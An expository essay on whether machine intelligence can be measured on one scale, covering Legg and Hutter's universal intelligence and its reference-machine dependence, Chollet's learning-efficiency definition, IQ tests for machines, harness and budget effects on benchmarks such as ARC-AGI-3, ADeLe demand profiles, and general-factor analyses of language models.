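The "wide range of environments" becomes every environment that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, and giving each the same weight above zero would make the weights add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter therefore give simpler environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The "correct" number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. With this weighting, agents that favour simple explanations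 will do better on average.

To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which gives the formula for universal intelligence:

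Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it. The sum runs over all the environments.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it is useless outside chess, which is only one fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, so they allow that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people.

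The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described in 2000. At every step, AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit what it has observed so far, gives simpler ones more weight, works through every possible future and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can calculate K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know whether shorter ones ever finish running, and there is no general way to find out. For the same reason, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, even though they can only check for some kinds.

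### The choice of reference machine

A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and they differ as programming languages do. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists. A machine resembling Prolog, a language built around logical rules, would give more weight to environments governed by such rules.

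Changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.4 in the first and 1.0 in the second, while agent B earns 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second. On one reference machine, the environments have complexities of 2 and 4 bits respectively, and on another they have complexities of 4 and 2 bits.

| Complexities | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | Score of A | Score of B |
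|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.1625 | 0.2 |
| 4 and 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.275 | 0.05 |

B is more intelligent on the first machine and A on the second, although each agent behaves the same way in both cases. B leads only if the first environment has more than 2.5 times the weight of the second, and a difference of about 1.3 bits in program length is enough to produce that ratio.

Legg and Hutter concede that a new reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but they argue that a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity limits the effect. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if a translator comes first, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. For a string whose shortest program has a billion bits, an extra 100 hardly matters. But in the formula for Υ each extra bit halves an environment's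 weight, so a 100-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine the score almost completely, although nearly all environments are more complex. A translator of ordinary length can therefore reorder the weights of these environments. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), shows that a suitable machine can make any agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in a single environment chosen by the tester.

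### Stupid versions of AIXI

AIXI also needs a reference machine, because it weights environments by their complexity. If AIXI and the measure use the same machine, AIXI has the maximum score by definition. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined what happens when the machines differ. They used a slightly wider class of environments than the 2007 definition and discounted later rewards, but scores still lie between 0 and 1.

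They prove that, whatever machine the measure uses, some version of AIXI built on another machine scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For any given AIXI, there is also a version of the measure on which it scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1. They also prove that every computable policy (any rule for choosing actions that a computer could follow), including "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some version of the measure. If only a fixed number of steps matter, there is even a machine on which all policies get the same score.

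The main device in these proofs is what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to environments before it has seen anything. For any computable policy, there is an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. If the reference machine is chosen so that this environment has a very short program, AIXI gives the environment a high prior probability, about 99 per cent in one version. The expected reward for departing from the policy is then at most 0.0099, so AIXI will never depart as long as the expected reward for following it is more than 0.01.

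AIXI cannot learn from experience that it is mistaken, because it would observe the same things in the punishing environment as in the ordinary ones for as long as it follows the policy. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If the policy gets every third digit right, AIXI can keep earning only a third of the points, while random guessing would earn half. Leike's later work, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops a computable variant of AIXI from acting at all.

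One remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, favouring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. A dogmatic agent would then occasionally test its dogma. But one exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to take actions that it already rates as probably very damaging or dangerous. Exploration also fixes only the agent. The weights in Υ still come from a reference machine that someone has to choose.

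These theorems show only that the results hold for at least one reference machine. Leike and Hutter don't show that switching between two sensible reference machines would change the ranking of any pair of real systems, and they call the machines in their proofs unnatural. But the theorems do rule out the strongest defence of Υ, that the choice of machine makes no important difference.

### Looking for a natural machine

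Legg and Hutter suggest excluding contrived reference machines by limiting how many states and symbols a machine may have, but this requires a standard of simplicity for the machines themselves. They expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly capable agents, and they report that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to such changes either.

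The mathematician Markus Müller tried to find such a definition in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. He starts with an ordinary computer and a string of a million random bits. The shortest program that prints the string on this computer is about a million bits long. Müller then describes a second computer that prints the string if its input is 0, and behaves like the ordinary computer after an initial 1, so its shortest program for the string is one bit long. The second computer is obviously the stranger of the two, but the standard theory treats all universal computers as equals.

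Müller noticed that odd computers are hard to imitate. The second computer needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs the whole million-digit string to imitate the second. He therefore considered a random walk in which each computer, fed random input, turns into one of those it can imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, computers it visited often would count as natural and those it rarely visited would not. He proved that the walk never settles. There are chains of computers in which each imitates the next with a probability ever closer to 1, like a computer virus copying itself with small changes, and the walk can follow such a chain forever without returning. The method works for some restricted collections of computers, but then someone has to choose the collection. Müller argues that every other attempt must also fail, because the mathematics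 does not determine which string of digits should stand for which object.

A cruder rule would accept any machine that needs only short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter reply that someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The rule might also fail to exclude their own examples of bad machines. In the 99 per cent case, the dogmatic machine needs about seven extra bits to run any program written for the standard one. The translator in the other direction has to contain a description of the policy, but that description is short if the policy is "do nothing".

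### The measure in practice

Even without a unique natural machine, reasonable reference machines might give similar enough results. Legg and Veness looked for evidence by turning Υ into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They based their reference machine on BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, generated random programs in it and used each program as an environment. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so they could get the weights by sampling, without calculating K. They discarded programs that ran for too long and ran the rest with both normal and reversed rewards, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

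Legg and Veness tested an agent that acted at random, one that mostly repeated whichever action had brought the best rewards, and three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, which also takes observations into account. They also tested MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order they expected, with MC-AIXI first. The results were much the same when they changed the number of symbols or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation in the output.

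That is encouraging, but Legg and Veness admit that a single reference machine with minor variations is only one data point. Trial length did affect the order, because MC-AIXI learns slowly and fell in the ranking when trials were shorter. Choosing a trial length therefore means deciding how much quick learning counts against eventual skill.

Legg and Veness report a more worrying result for comparisons between machines and people. On a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, humans did no better than a simple Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspect this was because the test's environments followed simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. If so, whether a simple program equals a human depends on the choice of environments, and a claim of superintelligence is also a comparison between machines and people.

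Legg and Veness describe an alternative to simple reference machines, which favour small abstract puzzles. A much more complex machine could imitate the structure of the real world, so that each challenge would be about as common in the test as in life. Facts about the world would then help to set the weights. But such a machine would be far harder to build, and the score would measure success in one world instead of across all possible ones.

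Work on tests of this family continues. In the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the 1990s, people or machines continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. The test rates each question's difficulty using a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter note that it uses only questions with one answer clearly simpler than the rest, which makes it less sensitive to the reference machine. But the test-taker never has to act on anything or explore. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes an "LLM-referenced" C-test (LLM stands for large language model). When Genewein and colleagues turn from theory to forecasting, however, they recommend the method of Ho and colleagues, which combines scores from existing benchmarks.

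### Learning instead of performance

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to scoring performance at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that stores past situations and looks up the most similar one has hardly any ability to deal with anything new, but with unlimited examples it could master any video game. Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". A simplified version of his formula is:

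I = average over tasks T of [ω_T θ_T Σ_C p(C) · G / (P + E)]

The threshold θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving task T, and ω_T is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to the threshold, each weighted by its probability p(C). G is the task's generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution the system cannot get from its starting state and the simplest program that fits its training. P is the share of the solution it already has at the start, and E is the relevant new information it receives during training.

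As an invented example, suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task for which G is 0.5, and P is 0.2 for both. If the first needs experience of 0.3, its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1. If the second needs 0.8, its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. The first system counts as twice as intelligent on this task, although both end up equally good at it.

Universal intelligence also favours fast learners, because they start earning reward sooner. But built-in knowledge counts in a machine's favour under universal intelligence and against it under Chollet's formula, so the two definitions can rank the same two machines in opposite orders. Legg and Hutter reject a similar idea, that intelligence should be relative to computing resources. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024)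 takes a middle position. It doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Skill and learning efficiency are both useful measures, since skill shows what a machine can do now and learning efficiency is a better guide to how it will cope with problems its developers didn't foresee.

Chollet's definition still depends on a chosen set of tasks, and he doesn't claim otherwise. He says the values ω_T define a "subjective frame of reference", and he calls the thresholds subjective too. If one system learns puzzles more efficiently and another learns navigation more efficiently, which one counts as more intelligent depends on the values. Chollet also measures the length of solutions on a fixed universal Turing machine, so G, P and E depend on the choice of reference machine.

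Chollet thinks this dependence on scope is unavoidable. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same, so one method can be better than another only if some problems count for more. He regards human intelligence as specialised too. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that matter to people. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles meant to require only knowledge that humans are born with, such as basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes.

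### How arbitrary are the weights?

Legg and Hutter show that a single scale for all agents can be defined. But their definition gives a different scale for each reference machine, and no ranking holds across all of them. If two agents would ever respond differently to the same history, one scores higher under some reference machine and the other scores higher under another, because no agent dominates another over all computable environments. The objection that the weighting is arbitrary is therefore correct when the aim is to rank every possible machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this objection informally, and Leike and Hutter's theorems make it precise.

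Occam's razor makes the weights less arbitrary but not unique. It gives a reason to weight simpler environments more heavily, but no way to decide which of two environments is simpler when the answer depends on the choice of reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies a more basic assumption in the formula, that success in one environment can be compared with success in another. Legg and Hutter make this comparison possible by measuring success in every environment as reward, with the same upper limit.

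The charge is weaker against a comparison with a stated scope. Chollet allows that a machine could learn human tasks more efficiently than people do, or learn a wider range of them, and he would call either an intelligence beyond that of humans. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also has a stated scope, "domains of interest." People can disagree about how much each domain should count, but they know the tasks involved.

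## Does the size of an intelligence mean anything for a machine?

IQ is the most familiar number for the size of a human mind. Someone who says that a machine's intelligence has no size may mean that IQ doesn't apply to machines, that the quantities a machine clearly has are not intelligence, or that nobody knows exactly what to measure.

### IQ is a rank among people

Testers give the same questions to a large sample of people and work out the average score μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores spread. They then convert a raw score X:

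IQ = 100 + 15 (X − μ) / σ

A person with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average and scores higher than about 98 per cent of people. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest IQ among eight billion people is about 195, and any number above that doesn't correspond to a living person's rank. The IQ of 6,455 that Bostrom ridiculed would be more than 420 standard deviations above average. On a test where one standard deviation is ten questions, a machine with that IQ would have to answer over 4,200 more questions correctly than the average person.

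Ranking a machine against other machines doesn't help measure the size of its intelligence. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), the computer scientists Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the notion of an average machine ridiculous, because there is no standard population of machines to average over. Anyone can make a million copies of a weak program, and if the copies counted, every better machine would rise in the ranking without improving. Designers of human tests also judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong. This is unreliable for machines, because a programmer can write a program that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones.

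Dowe had already helped to show how little a machine's IQ can mean. In 2003, he and his colleague Sanghi reported on a program of about 960 lines that an undergraduate wrote with a quarter of a semester's work. It checked number series for common patterns, such as squares and Fibonacci sequences, and used a list of 25,143 words to fill in missing beginnings and endings. For most other kinds of question, it got the score expected from guessing. It still beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests, and did slightly better than people on Hernández-Orallo's C-test, whose difficulty levels come from mathematics rather than a human sample. A short test is a useful sample of a person's abilities because people who are good at completing series tend to be good at many other things, whereas this program had no other abilities.

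Giving IQ tests to language models adds further problems. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, reports IQs from 85 to 121 for recent models. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 121.4 by one standard method and 80.7 by another. When an AI judge marked the answers for content, GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four abilities tested, yet its IQ was lower, at 100. No set of positive weights on the four abilities could produce that order. The preprint is also inconsistent about how factual questions were marked, so it is poor evidence about these models, but it does show how easily the conversion to an IQ can go wrong.

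Raw scores can still be compared when machines and people answer the same questions. But converting a score to a rank is meaningless beyond the human range, and a machine's score is a much weaker guide to its other abilities than a person's score is.

### The quantities a machine does have

A machine has parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), memory, speed and computing power, all of which have units and a true zero. Davis objected that nobody knows how such quantities relate to intelligence across species. Researchers have measured part of the relationship for language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes their "scaling laws", under which errors in predicting text fall smoothly along a power law if developers increase parameters, training data and computation in the right proportions. Each tenfold increase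 then cuts the error by the same proportion.

Kearns found that statistical methods meant to uncover hidden abilities often recover a stand-in for the number of parameters, because size predicts test results so strongly. He considers this a flaw in the methods, since size influences ability but is not the same thing. His own statistical model uses size to help estimate ability but keeps the two separate, and it predicts results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately.

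Size also affects some abilities more than others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 language models and found that knowledge depended mostly on size, while reasoning models did better on logic and quantitative problems. Parameter count is therefore a rough guide to how much a model knows and a poorer one to how well it reasons.

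### One model, many scores

Even with a perfect test of intelligence, someone would still have to decide what to test. Training produces a set of parameters, or weights, which do nothing until someone runs them. To act, a model needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a task. Someone also has to decide how long the model may think and how many copies to run.

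ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC benchmark, consists of simple games whose rules and goals the player must discover without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives the model's results in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

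| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

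Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. More effort didn't always help in the standard harness, where "low" scored half as much as "none". The maximum-effort run was the cheapest in each harness.

OpenAI had explained the likely cause two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also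 support this explanation. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a harness that keeps a full log that the model can search with code, and reports a gain of 18 points over the same kind of coding agent without a log.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

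ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because the standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Neither percentage is more truly Astra's score than the other. Human testing has a milder version of this problem. In *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose limited means of output would have greatly lowered his scores on conventional intelligence tests without making him any less intelligent. But a person has one body, one working speed and no copies, so testers have an obvious default setup, which they lack for a set of weights.

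Changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 63 command-line tasks in several harnesses. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and Astra solved 38. One reason is that PI sets no time limit on commands, so an agent can wait indefinitely for a command that never finishes. Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands.

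Some of these differences may be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on coding tasks in three harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. Swapping the harness changed the outcome on about 13 per cent of their 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same set-up. They estimate that a test with 45 tasks will detect a difference of a dozen points between harnesses only about half the time. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, though Astra's 19-task lead in PI is much harder to explain that way.

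Where Liu and Han had enough data to bound the difference between harnesses, it was usually no more than 5 points. The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode, one of the three harnesses, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. These differences were small compared with the gap between models. The weakest model solved 10 to 15 of the hard tasks, depending on the harness and the run, while the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 to 38. The choice of harness matters most when two models have similar scores, or when a harness leaves out something a model depends on, as the standard harness did with Astra's reasoning.

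### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, each a different way of being "larger". A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that people are smarter than other animals.

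He expects them to be good at different things. Speed helps most with long sequences of steps that must be done in order, numbers help with work that divides into parts, and some problems may be beyond both unless the quality of thinking improves. He also argues that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so the differences between them might not last.

Users of trained models can, to some extent, buy more speed and more copies. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and a computer can check the answers, the chance that at least one of k copies succeeds is 1 − 0.9^k. That is 65 per cent for ten copies and more than 99.99 per cent for a hundred. Together, the copies then perform like a single, much better model. But if each copy has no chance of solving the problem, a million copies will also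 fail. Extra copies help less when they all make the same mistake, or when nobody can recognise the right answer.

The score of a model is therefore a function of its budget, and the curves for two systems can cross. In this invented example, A is better at first and B makes better use of money:

| Budget per task | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40 | 20 |
| $10 | 50 | 50 |
| $100 | 55 | 80 |

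A scores twice as high as B at $1, they tie at $10, and B leads by 25 points at $100. A company that answers millions of routine questions should use A, and a laboratory looking for one difficult proof should use B. Which is the larger intelligence therefore depends on the budget. Averaging the scores still requires choosing which budgets to include, because B leads by 50 to 48.3 over all three, but A leads by 45 to 35 over the two smaller ones.

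One system can dominate others across budgets, just as one could across mathematics and negotiation in the earlier example. A third system with scores of 50, 60 and 85 would beat both A and B at every budget, so ranking it first would not require choosing a budget. Something similar can happen with real systems. In PI, Astra solved 60 per cent of Li and colleagues' tasks at $4.66 each, while Claude Opus 5 solved 30 per cent at $20.28 each. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model's scores typically level off as its thinking time increases, so the choice of budget may also matter less when budgets are large.

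Comparing a machine with people requires a budget for the people too. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It calculated that the electricity to run a tester's brain for that time would cost 0.067 cents. The two figures differ by a factor of about 19,000, so a machine could be far cheaper than a person by one method and far more expensive by the other. Good's and Bostrom's definitions of a superior machine include no budget, so a system that outdid every expert, but only at a billion dollars a question, might satisfy them and have little effect on the world.

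### Measuring against the demands of tasks

One answer to the objection about populations is to define a scale by what tasks require instead of by how other test-takers perform. A weightlifter's best lift, for example, is measured in kilograms and stays the same whoever else competes. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built such a system for language models, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

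They began with 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, which can also make it harder. A rubric for each scale describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. In one example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and doesn't see Anne move it to a box. Working out where Sally will look may demand level 4 in modelling other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

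A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. The team checked the model's ratings against human ratings. To profile another model, they give it the questions and plot how its success rate falls as the demand on each scale rises. Microsoft's *ADeLe* defines the model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. METR defines its time horizon in the same way, but produces one number instead of 18.

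Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with an example that uses four abilities. A system whose profile is (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task that demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is 2 and the task needs 4. Its surplus in the third ability doesn't make up for the shortage. For real predictions, they train a separate program to estimate a model's chance of success from a question's demands.

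The ADeLe Team grades these predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Across the 15 models, the team reports values between 0.775 and 0.882 on new questions from familiar tasks, and between 0.732 and 0.851 on tasks that were entirely new to the predictor. Microsoft describes the result as about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which doesn't mean that 88 out of 100 predictions were correct.

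The profiles also help to explain conflicting test results. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another, because the second is far more demanding. A model's level on each scale does not change when a stronger model appears. The ADeLe Team criticises the Epoch Capabilities Index for using a scale that does depend on which models and benchmarks are included.

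ADeLe still requires some choices, including which abilities to measure. Other researchers have drawn up different lists, and the ADeLe Team replies that the initial list matters less than whether it predicts results. The first version covers models up to OpenAI's o1, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. A profile also describes a model under particular conditions. If more thinking time or a better harness raises the success rate on demanding questions, the profile changes, so the conditions must be reported with it.

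A profile does not provide a total either. Take the system with profile (1, 2, 4, 2) and another with (3, 3, 1, 2). Both add up to 9. On a task that demands (0, 1, 4, 0), the first should succeed and the second should fail, and on a task that demands (3, 2, 0, 1), the reverse should happen. The totals would predict that both systems perform equally on each task, because adding up the abilities discards their individual levels, which the predictions depend on. Someone could still weight the abilities by how often real tasks need them, but the total would then be different for a hospital and a law firm. This fits the earlier view in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (Hernandez-Orallo, 2017) that intelligence is "a conglomerate of behavioural features" with no gold standard.

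## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that how much a single score leaves out depends on whether systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century.

### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Their scores are positively correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie on a falling one, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Spearman suggested that a single hidden variable, which he called g for general intelligence, explained the pattern.

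Researchers often measure the strength of such a pattern with principal component analysis. They first rescale each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. Five tests then have a total variance of 5. The first component is the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so that bigger weights alone can't increase the variance. If the first component has a variance of 3, it explains 60 per cent of the total. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

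In the simplest case, every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r. The first component then weights all the tests equally, and its share of the variance is:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of five tests has the same correlation, r, the first principal component explains 20 per cent of the variance in standardised scores when r is 0, 60 per cent when r is 0.5 and 92 per cent when r is 0.9. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share is typically 40 to 60 per cent in human data.

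Psychologists agree about the pattern but not about what produces it. Some regard g as a real capacity that causes people to do well or badly at everything, such as Spearman's "mental energy" or the efficiency of a person's neurons. Others regard it as a summary that has no effect on performance, much as an index of share prices summarises a market. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without any general capacity. If the mind has 100 unrelated skills and each test draws equally on 50 of them, chosen at random, any two tests will share about 25 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component explains 55 per cent of the variance, which is well within the range found in humans. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out separate and help one another to grow.

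Krakauer reports that the general factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that the general factor, g, predicts school results, job performance and health. Both findings could hold whether g causes performance on the tests or only summarises it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to build a more intelligent machine, because improving a single cause would improve every ability, but without one they may have to improve many skills separately.

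### The same methods applied to language models

Several researchers have repeated these analyses with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used the results of GPT-3 and other early systems on HELM, a large set of benchmarks for language models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the largest sample in 2024. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers in the same way. Krakauer collected published scores, mostly from the developers' own reports.

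| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (first of three) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Some of these figures come from factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but sets aside the variance unique to each test. Zhu counts the same model at different reasoning settings separately, so his 96 entries include some near-duplicates.

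Burnell and colleagues seem to disagree with the rest. They concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic" and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, predicting text, and reasoning. The factors explained 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variance. Much of the disagreement comes from the method. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, dividing the shared variance among them to make each easier to interpret. The average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, which implies that a single unrotated component would explain at least 58 per cent of the variance. They also tested few models for so many tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly (0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90).

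One of their results is still hard to explain with a single dimension. Models given instruction tuning, which is extra training in following users' requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). If the models differed only in one general ability, instruction tuning would go with higher scores on both or lower scores on both.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for those in the same category (0.79).

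Correlations this high make dominance far more common. If every pair of ten abilities correlates at 0.73 and the scores follow bell curves, the chance that one of two models beats the other on all ten is about 38 per cent, compared with 1 in 512 if the abilities were independent. In the other roughly 62 per cent of pairs, each model is better than the other at something.

The general factor's higher percentage in language models (66 to 90 per cent, against 40 to 60 in people) does not show that it is stronger in models, because the samples are not comparable. A sample that runs from early chatbots to the best recent models is like a group of toddlers and professors, in which almost any two tests would correlate strongly because the professors would beat the toddlers on both.

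### A smaller second dimension

Part of the variance that the first component leaves unexplained has a recognisable pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first component explained about half the variance, less than in most of the other studies, but Epoch's collection is more varied and has many gaps, which Epoch filled with estimates based on similar models.

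The second component was only about as large as random data might produce. Models with high values on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". This pattern matches Anthropic's well-known focus on coding and agents, which is a reason to take the component more seriously than its size alone justifies.

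*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a similar structure in a table of scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, with only 7.6 per cent of the cells filled. It calls the scores "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark are enough to reproduce most of the pattern in the known scores.

Zhu tested whether extra dimensions help to predict results. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step use of tools, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The additional factors also helped on average with the other eight benchmarks, but not when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the work benchmarks less well. Parallel analysis, a standard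 check that keeps only components larger than those in random data, found just one factor in the same scores. The extra dimensions therefore seem to be real but small, and most of the variation between language models on these benchmarks fits on one scale.

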